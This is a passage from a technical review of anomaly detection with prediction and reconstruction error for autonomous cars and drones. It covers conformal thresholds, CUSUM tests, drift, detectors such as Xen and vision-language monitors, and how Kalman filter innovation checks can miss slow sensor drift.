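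Suppose there are 999 calibration errors. If the new window is normal in the same way as the calibration windows, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, just as a real outcome was among a calibrated world model's sampled futures. The chance that it is among the ten largest is 1%. An alarm for every error above the tenth-largest calibration error therefore has a false alarm rate of 1% (or less, if some errors are equal). The rank is usually written as a p-value:

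p = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration errors, and the software raises an alarm when p is at or below the chosen rate. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of held-out normal errors is nearly the same method. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work that reinterprets the reconstruction-error threshold of an in-vehicle network intrusion detector in this way.

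The method needs a lot of calibration data when the target rate is very low. With 999 calibration errors, the lowest nonzero rate it can guarantee is one in 1,000. A rate of one in 13,000 would need about 13,000 calibration windows, or 11 hours of driving. A fitted curve can produce a threshold for such a rate from less data, but only by extrapolating.

The guarantee is also limited to false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that it is a property of the calibration procedure, not the detector. A detector that gave every window a random score would still keep its false alarm rate at 1%, but it would detect only 1% of anomalies.

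### Why consecutive frames break the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. Consecutive frames violate this assumption because each frame resembles the one before it.

Suppose the 999 calibration errors come from 100 seconds of driving in sunshine, and the car later spends 30 seconds in a tunnel. Every tunnel frame may have a higher error than every calibration frame. At ten frames per second, that would cause 300 false alarms in a row, instead of the three expected at a 1% false alarm rate. Taking more frames from the same 100 seconds would not help, since they would show the same street.

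Even when the calibration set has the right share of tunnels, false alarms can be concentrated in them. If tunnels make up 1% of all driving, the overall false alarm rate can be exactly 1% while nearly every tunnel frame raises a false alarm and hardly any other frame does. A driver who uses a tunnel every day would then get false alarms every day.

An engineer can calibrate on whole trips by recording the highest error in each of 99 normal trips and using the largest as the threshold. If trips are exchangeable, the next normal trip has a 1% chance of raising any false alarm, however similar its frames are to one another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar method to robots, with a threshold that changes over the course of a run. Its guarantee is only approximate when the robot does a task that is missing from the calibration runs. For vehicles, the drawback of calibrating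 on whole trips is that one unusual moment in a normal trip can set the threshold so high that mild faults go undetected.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives more weight to the more relevant calibration errors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* also cites a proof that ordinary conformal methods still work for many kinds of non-exchangeable data, with a weaker guarantee.

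### Adding up small increases

A threshold on single errors wastes information when a fault raises every error a little. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Suppose engineers know the distribution f of normal errors and the distribution g of errors after a change. At each step t, with error εₜ, the total becomes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)))

The logarithm is positive when the error is more typical of the changed state and negative when it is more typical of normal operation. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of normal operation does not delay a later alarm. The software raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit b.

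Suppose a program forecasts the paths of other cars, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average error is 1 metre in normal driving and 2 metres after a change. The logarithm then equals the error in metres minus 1.5. In the table, an isolated bad forecast occurs at step 3 and the change at step 6.

| Step | Error (m) | Added to total | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
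| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +0.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.1 | +0.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 3.4 |

With b = 3, the test raises no alarm at the isolated error but raises one at step 10, five steps into the change. No threshold on single errors could do both, because the isolated error is larger than any error after the change.

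Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined a running total with conformal p-values to monitor a simulated car's emergency braking. For each camera image, a variational autoencoder generated several slightly different copies, typically ten. The software calculated the error of each copy and its p-value against 2,040 calibration images, then combined the p-values into one number:

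M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

The integral in this formula averages over ε. M stays small when the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and grows very fast when many are close to zero. Ten evenly spread p-values give about 0.3, while ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million, whose natural logarithm is 19. At each step the software added the logarithm of M to the total and subtracted a constant δ. With δ = 6 and a limit of 156, one of the settings in the paper, the software would raise an alarm after 12 or 13 frames if the logarithm stayed at 19.

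They trained the autoencoder on images with light rain or none, and tested it in 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of these, the rain grew heavier than any in the training data. The detector caught all 92 and raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal approaches, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was just under a second, during which a car at their test speeds travels about 25 metres. In one normal approach, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, but the p-values recovered once the car had passed it.

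The conformal guarantee does not apply to these alarms. All ten copies come from the same image, so a badly reconstructed sign lowers all ten p-values at once. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose δ and the limit by searching for values that gave a short delay, rather than deriving them from a chosen false alarm rate. There is also little data on false alarms. One of the approaches lasted seven seconds, and if the others were similar, the 108 normal ones add up to less than 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time rules out only rates above about 14 an hour.

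### Two kinds of normal driving

A single f describes normal errors poorly when a trip goes from a busy city centre to a motorway, because other cars' paths are harder to forecast in the city. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) examined the errors of two forecasting networks on three traffic datasets and found two overlapping groups, one low and one high. The high-error group's share ranged from 6% on a motorway dataset to 42% on one of the urban datasets.

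Their mode-aware CUSUM uses a separate f for each group. At every step the software first decides which group the latest error more probably belongs to, given how common each group is. It then adds the logarithm to that group's own total and compares the total with that group's own limit. The limit adapts to the recent spread of errors in the group:

h = (2/d²) ln((1 − β)/α)

Here α is the target false alarm rate, β is the target missed detection rate, and d is the recent standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The software smooths h over time so that the limit does not change abruptly.

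The baseline was the method of *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an ordinary CUSUM that uses one distribution for all normal errors. The AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.93 with one forecasting network and from 0.89 to 0.95 with the other. In simulations where the two groups alternated in a pattern that Guo and Su consider close to real driving, the average delay fell by 30% to 40%, for example from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the group never changed, the delay fell by only 4%.

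The area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, roughly doubled but was still only 0.11 with one network and 0.20 with the other. The main results also assume that engineers know g, the distribution of errors after the change. When Guo and Su replaced g with a simple shift of the normal distribution, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to about 0.90 and the average delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4.

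The anomalies were recorded paths that an algorithm had altered to mislead the forecasting networks, so premise 3, that errors are larger on abnormal data, was largely built into the test. The software also infers the group from the error itself. If a failing sensor raises the errors on a quiet motorway to the level of a busy junction, the software may assign them to the high-error group, where they look normal. Guo and Su found that the number and speeds of nearby road users did not reliably indicate a switch between groups, so scene information may not easily correct this mistake.

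### When normal data change

All these methods use past data to choose a threshold or a distribution behind it. Premise 4 requires that choice to stay valid in service, and the main objection to that premise is drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data. When the weather changed, SelfOracle's false alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9%, although the car was not about to crash in the windows used to measure it.

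A threshold can also miss its target false-alarm rate when nothing has obviously changed. In *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones*, Ali, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate but measured 29.6%. The falling-ball threshold in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* raised alarms on about 69% of the physically possible events.

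In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella trace many of SelfOracle's false alarms to scenes that are normal but rare in the training recordings. The autoencoder reconstructs these scenes badly, although the driving network handles them well. To reduce these alarms, they retrain the monitor on data from the field, which takes less work than retraining the driving network because an autoencoder needs no labels.

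Deciding which field data are normal is difficult. Stocco and Tonella assume that a scene is normal if the car drives well through it. Their software looks for frames where the reconstruction error is above the threshold but the car stays near the middle of the road, within 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on a third, narrower track. Another version uses the driving network's uncertainty, which it measures by running the network 128 times with random parts switched off and calculating how much the steering angle varies.

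Software then retrains the autoencoder, giving more weight to the frames it reconstructed badly, and calculates a new threshold. With the best-performing kind of autoencoder, likely false alarms fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 using steering uncertainty and 3 using road position. Detection of failures in rain, which the training data did not include, improved from 73% to 91%. Results were less consistent with the narrowest code, only two numbers long, and on one track detection fell from 36% to 28%.

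Retraining can also make a network forget. Stocco and Tonella measured this as the change in error on frames that the autoencoder had previously reconstructed well. For one configuration, the average change was about 40, while the alarm thresholds were between 253 and 326. An earlier method, which duplicated the badly reconstructed frames, caused more forgetting and turned some true negatives into false alarms.

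These results are good evidence that retraining helps with false alarms on rare scenes, but weaker evidence that it helps with drift. The retrained monitors were tested on the same sunny tracks again, and the experiment did not include a lasting change such as a new camera or a new season.

### Learning the fault as normal

Retraining on field data can undermine premise 1, which requires that the training recordings contain only normal operation. A car may drive well through thin fog for several minutes before it leaves the road in thick fog. If its software adds the recordings from the thin fog to the training data, the monitor may give less warning the next time. Stocco and Tonella warn that a monitor could become less sensitive if the driving system copes with inputs that should count as anomalies, although they did not see this in their experiments.

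Slow faults are especially hard to detect when the threshold adapts to recent data. For example, a worn bearing in a drone's motor might raise the average error by 2% a week, starting from 0.038, while the autopilot compensates and every flight looks fine. The average error would pass a fixed threshold of 0.065 after about 27 weeks. But a threshold recalculated every week from recent flights would also rise by 2% a week, so after a year the error would have nearly tripled with no change in the alarm rate. The weighted conformal methods have the same weakness if they give recent errors more weight.

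An engineer can limit the damage by keeping an archive of the original recordings, as Stocco and Tonella suggest, and by testing each new monitor before it replaces the old one. The test should include known faults, because a monitor that has learned to treat a fault as normal will raise fewer alarms and so look better than the old one on field data alone.

*EvoEye* (2026) improves its monitor with extra simulated drives instead of unlabelled field data. The simulator records whether each drive ended in a safety failure, so nobody has to guess which data were normal. The monitor predicts failures from signals inside the driving system rather than from reconstruction error alone. Simulated drives are slow and expensive to run, so the method has to choose them carefully, and a search that keeps finding similar mistakes may miss others. The method also depends on how well the simulator imitates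 the road, and a change that nobody has simulated, such as a new make of camera, could still make the threshold wrong.

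## What the error catches and misses in road vehicles

A good threshold limits how often a car raises an alarm, but it cannot ensure that the alarms are relevant to driving. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition of the events a monitor should look for, called corner cases: a corner case occurs when a driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. An aircraft flying into the camera's view is hard to predict but irrelevant to driving, while an erratic pedestrian is a relevant object but matters little when far from the car and its path.

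A frame predictor's error measures only how unpredictable the image was. Mean squared error gives every pixel the same weight, so an aircraft and a pedestrian raise it equally if the network mispredicts the same number of pixels in each by the same amount.

### Adding relevance and location

To add relevance, Bolte and colleagues used another network that labels each pixel with one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person. Their software keeps the prediction error only at pixels in the eight classes that can move, which are people, riders and six kinds of vehicle. It then weights the error by height in the image:

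score = Σᵢ eᵢ² (1 − hᵢ/(H − 1))

Here eᵢ is the error at pixel i, hᵢ is the pixel's row counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. In an image with 256 rows, an error in row 51 has a weight of 0.8, and an error in the top row has a weight of zero.

The row is a rough measure of distance, because nearby things on the road appear lower in the image. But on a flat road even a very distant car appears near the horizon, roughly halfway up the image, so its pixels keep about half their weight. Bolte and colleagues write that a real system would typically measure distance with lidar and estimate the time to a collision.

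The class filter can also remove errors that matter. A mattress on the road, for example, belongs to none of the moving classes, and if the labelling network classifies it as road, the filter discards its error.

Bolte and colleagues tried the method on three demonstration videos from Cityscapes, training on two and testing on the third. The error was considerably higher in finely textured parts of the image, so they blurred the predicted and real frames before subtracting one from the other. In one video the highest score came when a pedestrian suddenly crossed the road on a bend. The score was also high when an oncoming car came close, which happens on most drives. The team knew of no labelled corner cases for driving, so they could not measure a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

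### Two collisions that a single error misses

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* describes a detector called Xen and begins with two collisions between other vehicles, filmed by dashcams. One happens at high speed in the distance, where the vehicles cover so few pixels that the error over the whole frame barely rises.

The other collision happens at low speed close to the camera. The vehicles are large in the image, but each moves smoothly, so a network that forecasts each vehicle's path makes only small errors. The collision also fits the 2019 definition poorly. That definition leaves out predictable situations on the grounds that the driving system will deal with them, and each of these slowly drifting vehicles is easy to predict.

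Xen combines three parts, trained separately on normal driving:

- The scene part works on whole frames. One network predicts the next frame from four earlier ones, and the score is the negative PSNR. An autoencoder also reconstructs a map of estimated depth and motion. It is there for slow events. If a car slips gently into the one in front, each frame is easy to predict, but normal recordings never show a car that close and still getting closer.
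- The interaction part is an autoencoder for pairs of road users. Its input is the boxes around two objects in three consecutive frames. Each box has four numbers, so the network compresses 24 numbers into a code of four. Two boxes that close in on each other without slowing enough should be hard to reconstruct, even if each box moves normally.
- The behaviour part forecasts each object's box up to ten frames ahead, which is one second. As in the method of Yao and colleagues, the score measures how much forecasts of the same moment disagree.

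Xen scales this disagreement by the height of the box. A 5-pixel disagreement is a quarter of the height of a distant car 20 pixels tall, but a fortieth of the height of a nearby car 200 pixels tall. The scaling raised the behaviour part's AUROC from 0.667 to 0.684.

### Combining the scores

The scene part gives two scores and the other parts one each. Software subtracts from each score its average on normal training data and divides by the standard deviation, to give all four a similar range. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then smooths the scores. With the paper's noise settings, the estimate moves about 27% of the way towards each new score. If a score jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there, the estimate is 1.1 after one frame, 1.9 after two and 2.4 after three. The final score is based on the average of the four estimates.

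Averaging the four scores reduces noise, but it also dilutes an anomaly that only one part detects. Suppose each score has a threshold of 2 standard deviations above its normal average, and the combined threshold is the average of the four, which is also 2. If three scores stay at their normal average, the fourth has to reach 8 standard deviations above its own to raise an alarm.

The interaction part has the same weakness, because its score averages the errors of up to 20 pairs of nearby objects. If one pair has ten times the usual error and the other 19 are normal, the average rises by only 45%. Measuring error on objects instead of pixels helps with small, distant vehicles, but averaging can still hide their errors on a crowded road.

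### How well Xen did

The test used DoTA, a collection of dashcam clips from several continents, with 3,275 videos for training and 1,490 for testing. Each clip contains one anomalous event, usually a crash, and training used only the frames before it began. The labels mark an anomaly as starting when it becomes inevitable, often before any contact, so early detection raises the score. The table gives the AUROC for all frames, and separately for events that did and did not involve the car with the camera.

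| Detector | All events | Camera car involved | Only others involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video autoencoder | 0.587 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Frame predictor of Liu and colleagues | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| Object forecaster of Yao and colleagues | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.656 |
| Xen, scene part | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| Xen, scene and interaction parts | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.677 |
| Xen, all three parts | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.706 |

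Frame-wide errors worked better when the camera car was in the accident, because the whole image then changes. Adding the interaction part helped most with accidents between other road users, as intended. The paper gives no score for the interaction part alone, but the behaviour part alone scored 0.684 and the autoencoder for depth and motion scored 0.641.

The object forecaster failed when there was nothing to track, such as when the camera car left the road. Its AUROC in those cases was 0.441, compared with 0.720 for the frame predictor. All the detectors struggled with sideways collisions between other vehicles, the type in the two opening examples. Xen's AUROC on these was 0.668 and the frame predictor's was 0.596.

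With an AUROC of 0.744, Xen is better than its predecessors but far from a reliable alarm.

Labels improve the results considerably. *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models* (2025) started from VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, and trained it further on DoTA's labelled events. On a different accident dataset, DADA-2000, the AUROC ranged from 0.816 to 0.866 across versions of the model. The test sets differ, so the gap to Xen is only approximate. Self-supervised learning still contributed to these results through VideoMAE's pretraining, although the alarm did not use prediction error.

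### Scores that depend on the future

Many earlier video detectors, including the frame predictor of Liu and colleagues, rescale the scores within each video to run from 0 to 1. The Xen team dropped this step and illustrated why with two short videos, each with two normal frames followed by three abnormal ones.

| | Normal frames | Abnormal frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video A, raw scores | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 |
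| Video B, raw scores | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.6, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Video A, rescaled | 0, 0.5 | 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| Video B, rescaled | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1, 0.8 |

After rescaling, every abnormal frame scores at least 0.6 and every normal frame at most 0.5, so the AUROC is 1. With the raw scores, the AUROC is 0.75. The normal frames of video B score higher than the abnormal frames of video A, so no fixed threshold on the raw scores can catch the accident in video A without raising false alarms in video B.

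Rescaling uses scores from later in the video, which a car on the road does not have yet, and assumes that every video contains an anomaly. The Xen team reproduced the object forecaster's published result to within 0.1 points out of 100, but the score fell significantly once they removed the rescaling and included all the test videos.

The detector of Bolte and colleagues also rescales its scores, but its online version can use only the frames received so far. Any frame with the highest error yet therefore gets a score of 1, even in the first quiet minute of a trip.

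Xen's own test still favors it because most clips begin with normal driving. Starting the Kalman filter at the first frame, with scores that assume normal driving, raised the AUROC from 0.744 to 0.751. According to the paper, this gain should shrink on longer videos. DoTA also has no anomaly-free trips, so the results do not show how many false alarms Xen would raise per hour.

### Lidar

Paint and shadows affect lidar less than they affect cameras, but outdoor lidar points are sparse and irregular. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* that the size of the reconstruction error at a single point is ambiguous, because normal variation can cause a large error and an unusual object can produce a small one.

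The method uses the pattern of the error as well as its size. For each point, the network reconstructs 384 numbers that describe the point and its surroundings, and the software computes the Mahalanobis distance of the errors from their normal pattern. Suppose two of the errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same size, because the squares in each pair add up to 2. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 for the first pair and 20 for the second, because the errors in the second pair go in opposite directions.

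The software then averages the scores over neighbouring points and earlier scans. It also checks whether each point's type normally occurs in such surroundings.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) published a set of lidar and camera recordings with unexpected objects on the road. On these recordings, a reconstruction method had an average precision of 0.851, compared with 0.890 for the best method based on recognising classes of object. Each approach found objects that the other missed, and reconstruction raised fewer false alarms in scenes with no anomaly. Combining the two gave the best results.

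The researchers inserted artificial obstacles into the training scans and trained the network to keep its error on them above a minimum, so the method does not learn from normal recordings alone. They also started from a network that earlier researchers had pretrained. The result is therefore good evidence that reconstruction error is useful for lidar, but weaker evidence that a model trained only on normal driving would do as well.

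### Internal messages and reported positions

A car's control units exchange messages about the engine, brakes and steering over an internal network, usually a CAN bus. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Lebaku, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on attacks on this network. Researchers at Korea University recorded these messages in a real car to study hacking, and other teams have trained neural networks to detect random or forged messages. The review describes such detection as efficient but gives no detection rates.

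Reconstruction error would miss an attack that forges both wheel speeds consistently, because the relation between them stays intact, as it did with the unit-conversion bug.

Lebaku and colleagues simulated ten cars that broadcast their positions to one another while following each other along a 30-kilometre lane at about 10 metres per second. They trained two models to forecast every car's position over the next 5 seconds from the previous 15. The attacks altered one car's perceived distance to the car ahead, for example by making it ten times too large. That car then sped up and braked unevenly, so the forecast error can reveal the attack only after the attack has changed how the car drives.

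One model, a stacked LSTM, had an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect. But its average error was 82 units, presumably metres, which is more than eight seconds of travel at the simulated speed. R² can be so high despite this error because positions vary over 30 kilometres. The other model, a random forest, had an average error of 5.7. The team set thresholds at the 95th percentile of the normal errors but reported no detection rates, and they warn that the LSTM's threshold may miss smaller disruptions.

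### Unfamiliar but safe conditions

Aggressive lane changes and fast driving through busy city streets commonly cause false alarms in Xen. The Xen team writes that the resulting rise in the score cannot be distinguished from one caused by an anomaly, and suggests adding the car's own motion as an input.

Novel appearance is another cause. A car painted in bright colours for a special event would raise the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on colour images. This is why Xen's autoencoder uses depth and motion instead, and it may also explain part of its advantage over the autoencoder that reconstructs ordinary images (0.641 against 0.587).

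Unfamiliar weather is a third cause, and it affects lidar as well as cameras such as SelfOracle's. Bogdoll and colleagues' survey of anomaly detection in driving describes research showing that rain makes lidar scans sparser and noisier and weakens the returning light.

An alarm in safe but unfamiliar conditions can still be useful. The same survey describes an autoencoder trained on images from one driving dataset. Researchers compared the distribution of its PSNR on those images with the distribution on images from other datasets. The more the two distributions differed, the more accuracy a network that labels road scenes tended to lose on the new images. A rise in error on a wet evening may therefore be a sign that the car's perception has become less reliable, even if nothing on the road is dangerous. The comparison needs a batch of images, so it is better at detecting a change in conditions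 than a sudden event.

### Detectors that judge the meaning of a scene

Some dangers involve no unusual movement. A child running away from a parent moves just like a child running towards one. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tests such cases with 108 mostly simulated clips of events such as a child running from a guardian, a police chase or a dog leaving its owner. Many of the normal clips show the same setting without the worrying event.

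The frame predictor of Liu and colleagues scored an AUROC of 0.446, slightly worse than guessing. Detectors that used language models scored between 0.396 and 0.508, even though language models should have an advantage here because they can describe how people relate to one another. The best detector overall, which learned without labels or language, scored 0.572.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues showed single frames to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images and text. The model answered yes when asked whether a scene contained anything dangerous or unusual, both for all 220 frames with an anomaly and for all 80 without one. Other questions produced more varied answers, but on average the model reported an anomaly in 68% of the abnormal frames and 76% of the normal ones. The experiment tested only one small model on still images, and a larger model given video might do better.

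Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, got better results with a larger model and by asking instead whether the car's action suited the scene. In one example, a car on a motorway brakes for a stop sign painted on a billboard. In another, a car drives over a fire hose across the road.

Prediction error is poorly suited to these cases. A frame predictor without action input may make a large error when a car brakes hard, whether or not the braking is justified. A world model that receives the braking command should predict the slowing scene correctly, so its error would stay low even if the car is braking for a picture.

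Their monitor works in two steps. The language model first receives 2.5 seconds of video ending before the car's decisive action, and states whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then uses a fixed rule to compare this answer with the car's estimated motion. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77% of the inappropriate actions and raised a false alarm on 12% of the appropriate ones. When the same model received a whole clip and gave a verdict in one step, it detected 54%, with false alarms on 7%.

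A variant of the monitor that used a hand-marked decision time for each clip caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to real hazards. The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 650 metres in that time. The method could be useful for reviewing recordings, but in this form it is much too slow to warn a moving car.

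Real failures are harder to collect. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, gathered 12 scenes that had caused problems for automated vehicles, such as a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. An object detector turned each image into a list of phrases, and four language models judged the list. For a truck printed with graphics resembling stop signs, one model called the scene an anomaly with 95% confidence and another with 14%.

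The test had no normal scenes, so it could not measure false alarms. The team had also given the object detector phrases written to match the 12 cases, including "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". A car on the road would not have phrases written in advance for the anomalies it encounters.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an anomaly as a breach of constraints stated in the model's prompt, rather than as a statistical deviation. This definition includes relevance, as Bolte and colleagues wanted, but the alarm depends on what the engineer wrote and how well the model applies it. Reconstruction error needs no stated constraints, so it can respond to hazards that nobody thought to describe, but it can also respond to bright paint and rain.

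According to Nguyen and colleagues, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which vehicles failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into motorway construction zones. They argue that cars need a system that warns of scenes the driving software cannot handle. Prediction error may not be enough to detect such scenes, because signs and cones are common in ordinary recordings and a closed ramp can look much like an open one.

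### What vehicle developers have published

The work of Bolte and colleagues is close to a developer's account, since one of them worked at Volkswagen Group Research, which supported the project. They describe two uses for the score. On board, it would be an extra warning alongside the driving system. Offline, engineers would use it to search large collections of recordings for unusual scenes, which they could store and use more often in training. The user would set the threshold according to how many scenes they wanted. They demonstrate the score on the Cityscapes video but do not report results from either use.

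Other companies train models whose error could serve as an alarm, but as far as their public accounts show, they don't use it that way. In their paper on world models, Bogdoll and colleagues mention that Wayve and Tesla train such models on recordings from their fleets. Wayve's GAIA-1 generates realistic driving videos from video, text and action inputs. No carmaker appears to have published how often an error-based alarm goes off in its vehicles, or whether recordings chosen by their error improved its driving software.

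Even for selecting training data, the error can become less useful over time. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that large collections of real driving contain unlabelled anomalies, which the model also learns. If a fleet often meets the same confusing roadworks, the model's error on them could fall until the search no longer selects them, even if the driving software still handles them badly.

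## What the error catches and misses in drones

Most drones already run a detector based on prediction error, without machine learning. Their autopilots use a Kalman filter, which estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation, predicts how these will change over the next moment, and corrects the prediction whenever a new sensor reading arrives. A learned detector is worth using only if it finds anomalies that this filter misses.

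### The check inside the autopilot

According to PX4's documentation, its filter makes forecasts from the inertial sensors. For example, a measured upward acceleration raises the forecast altitude. When a barometer or GPS reading arrives, the filter subtracts its forecast from the reading. The difference, called the innovation, is what control engineers call a residual.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 metres for the forecast altitude and 0.8 metres for the barometer's noise. The innovation then has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 metre. If the engineer sets the limit at five standard deviations, or 5 metres, an innovation of 1.5 metres gives a test ratio of 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the filter uses the reading. An innovation of 6 metres gives a ratio of 1.2, and the filter rejects the reading. *EKF2 Estimation System*, part of the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot,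 describes ratios below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors.

A wrong reading that passes this check can corrupt several of the filter's estimates at once. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that the filter uses a GPS position to correct its estimates of position, speed, angles and the bias of the rotation sensors.

By default, PX4 runs one filter, which protects against lost data but not against a sensor that reports badly wrong values. With enough processing power, it can run several, each using a different combination of inertial sensor and magnetometer. Software then selects the filter whose data agree best, so it can isolate a stuck sensor or a sudden change in bias.

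These checks test the sensors rather than the aircraft. PX4's forecast uses measured acceleration, not motor commands, so a chipped propeller that makes the drone sink should cause little innovation. The inertial sensors measure the sinking, and the forecast altitude falls along with the barometer's reading. Strong vibration is an exception because it corrupts the inertial readings. The altitude forecast can then drift so far that the filter rejects readings from a working barometer.

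### Slow drift and stuck sensors

A slow drift can pass the filter's check indefinitely. Suppose a drone hovers indoors without GPS, and its barometer drifts by r metres between readings. A much simplified filter forecasts that the altitude will stay the same and then moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each reading. If eₜ is the innovation at reading t, the next one is

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − K) eₜ + r

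because each correction removes a share K of the gap and the drift adds r. The innovation settles at r/K. With r = 0.01 metres and K = 0.1, that is 0.1 metres, or a test ratio of 0.02. After 1,000 readings the estimate is almost 10 metres wrong, and no check has failed.

A real filter also estimates speed and combines more sensors. Where GPS height is available, PX4 uses it to estimate the barometer's drift. Without such a reference, the problem remains. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) is about attackers who exploit this problem, since detectors based on residuals raise no alarm until the drift has accumulated enough to affect the estimated state.

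A network that forecasts the next reading from recent ones has the same weakness, because a step of one centimetre is too small to distinguish from noise. An autoencoder that receives altitude readings from several sources could detect the growing disagreement between them, but only if at least one source is not drifting too.

The formula also applies to a barometer that sticks during a climb. If the drone climbs at 1 metre per second and the barometer reports ten times a second, the gap between true and reported altitude grows by 0.1 metres with each reading. The innovation settles at 1 metre, a ratio of 0.2, so the filter keeps using the stuck sensor. In this simplified filter, the drone would have to climb faster than 5 metres per second for the readings to fail the check. If the barometer sticks while the drone hovers, its reading is correct, and no method can find the fault from the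 altitude readings until the drone changes altitude.

A healthy sensor can also give a constant reading. When a drone flies up a slope at a steady height above the ground, its downward distance sensor reports the same value while its altitude rises. According to PX4's documentation, the filter may reject the distance sensor in this case.

### What more channels add

A learned model can take in motor commands as well as sensor readings, and several flights that Kabaoglu and Sariel describe suggest why this helps. In one, the autopilot alternately raised and cut the thrust, and the distance sensor showed the height changing, but the filter's altitude estimate stayed flat because the filter had treated the real change as an outlier. A model that received thrust, distance and estimated altitude together might detect the contradiction.

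In another flight, the drone lost height while its thrust rose, because the motors had reached their limit. In a third, the estimated sideways position drifted and then jumped back to zero while roll and pitch barely changed, although a quadrotor normally has to tilt to move sideways.

Kabaoglu and Sariel also point out that a Kalman filter depends on noise figures that vary between individual sensors and change over time, and that manufacturers often publish only averages, if anything. A network can learn a particular drone's noise from its flights, but it also learns any wear the drone already had when the recordings began.

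### The sound of a damaged propeller

A microphone can detect wear that doesn't show up in the navigation sensors' readings. Ali and colleagues tried to find damaged propellers and motors from sound alone. Their main difficulty was that a healthy drone banking or turning can sound like a damaged one flying straight.

The recordings cover three commercial quadrotors in six manoeuvres: flying forwards, backwards, left and right, and turning clockwise and counterclockwise. The training set held 5,400 two-second segments from healthy drones, three hours in all. The evaluation set held 1,080 segments, about half of them from drones with partly cut propeller blades or deformed motor caps.

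Software first turns each segment into a spectrogram, and one network removes background noise. Such networks usually learn from pairs of noisy and clean recordings, but nobody can collect clean recordings of a drone in flight. The Noise2Noise method instead needs only two recordings of the same sound with different noise. The network learns to turn one into the other, and since it cannot predict the noise, it learns to output what the two share. These pairs can't be collected in flight either, so the team paired different recordings of the same drone type and manoeuvre. An autoencoder then compresses the cleaned spectrogram to 16 numbers and reconstructs it. It also receives the drone type and the manoeuvre, which adjust the scale and offset of the values inside its layers. The anomaly score is the mean squared reconstruction error.

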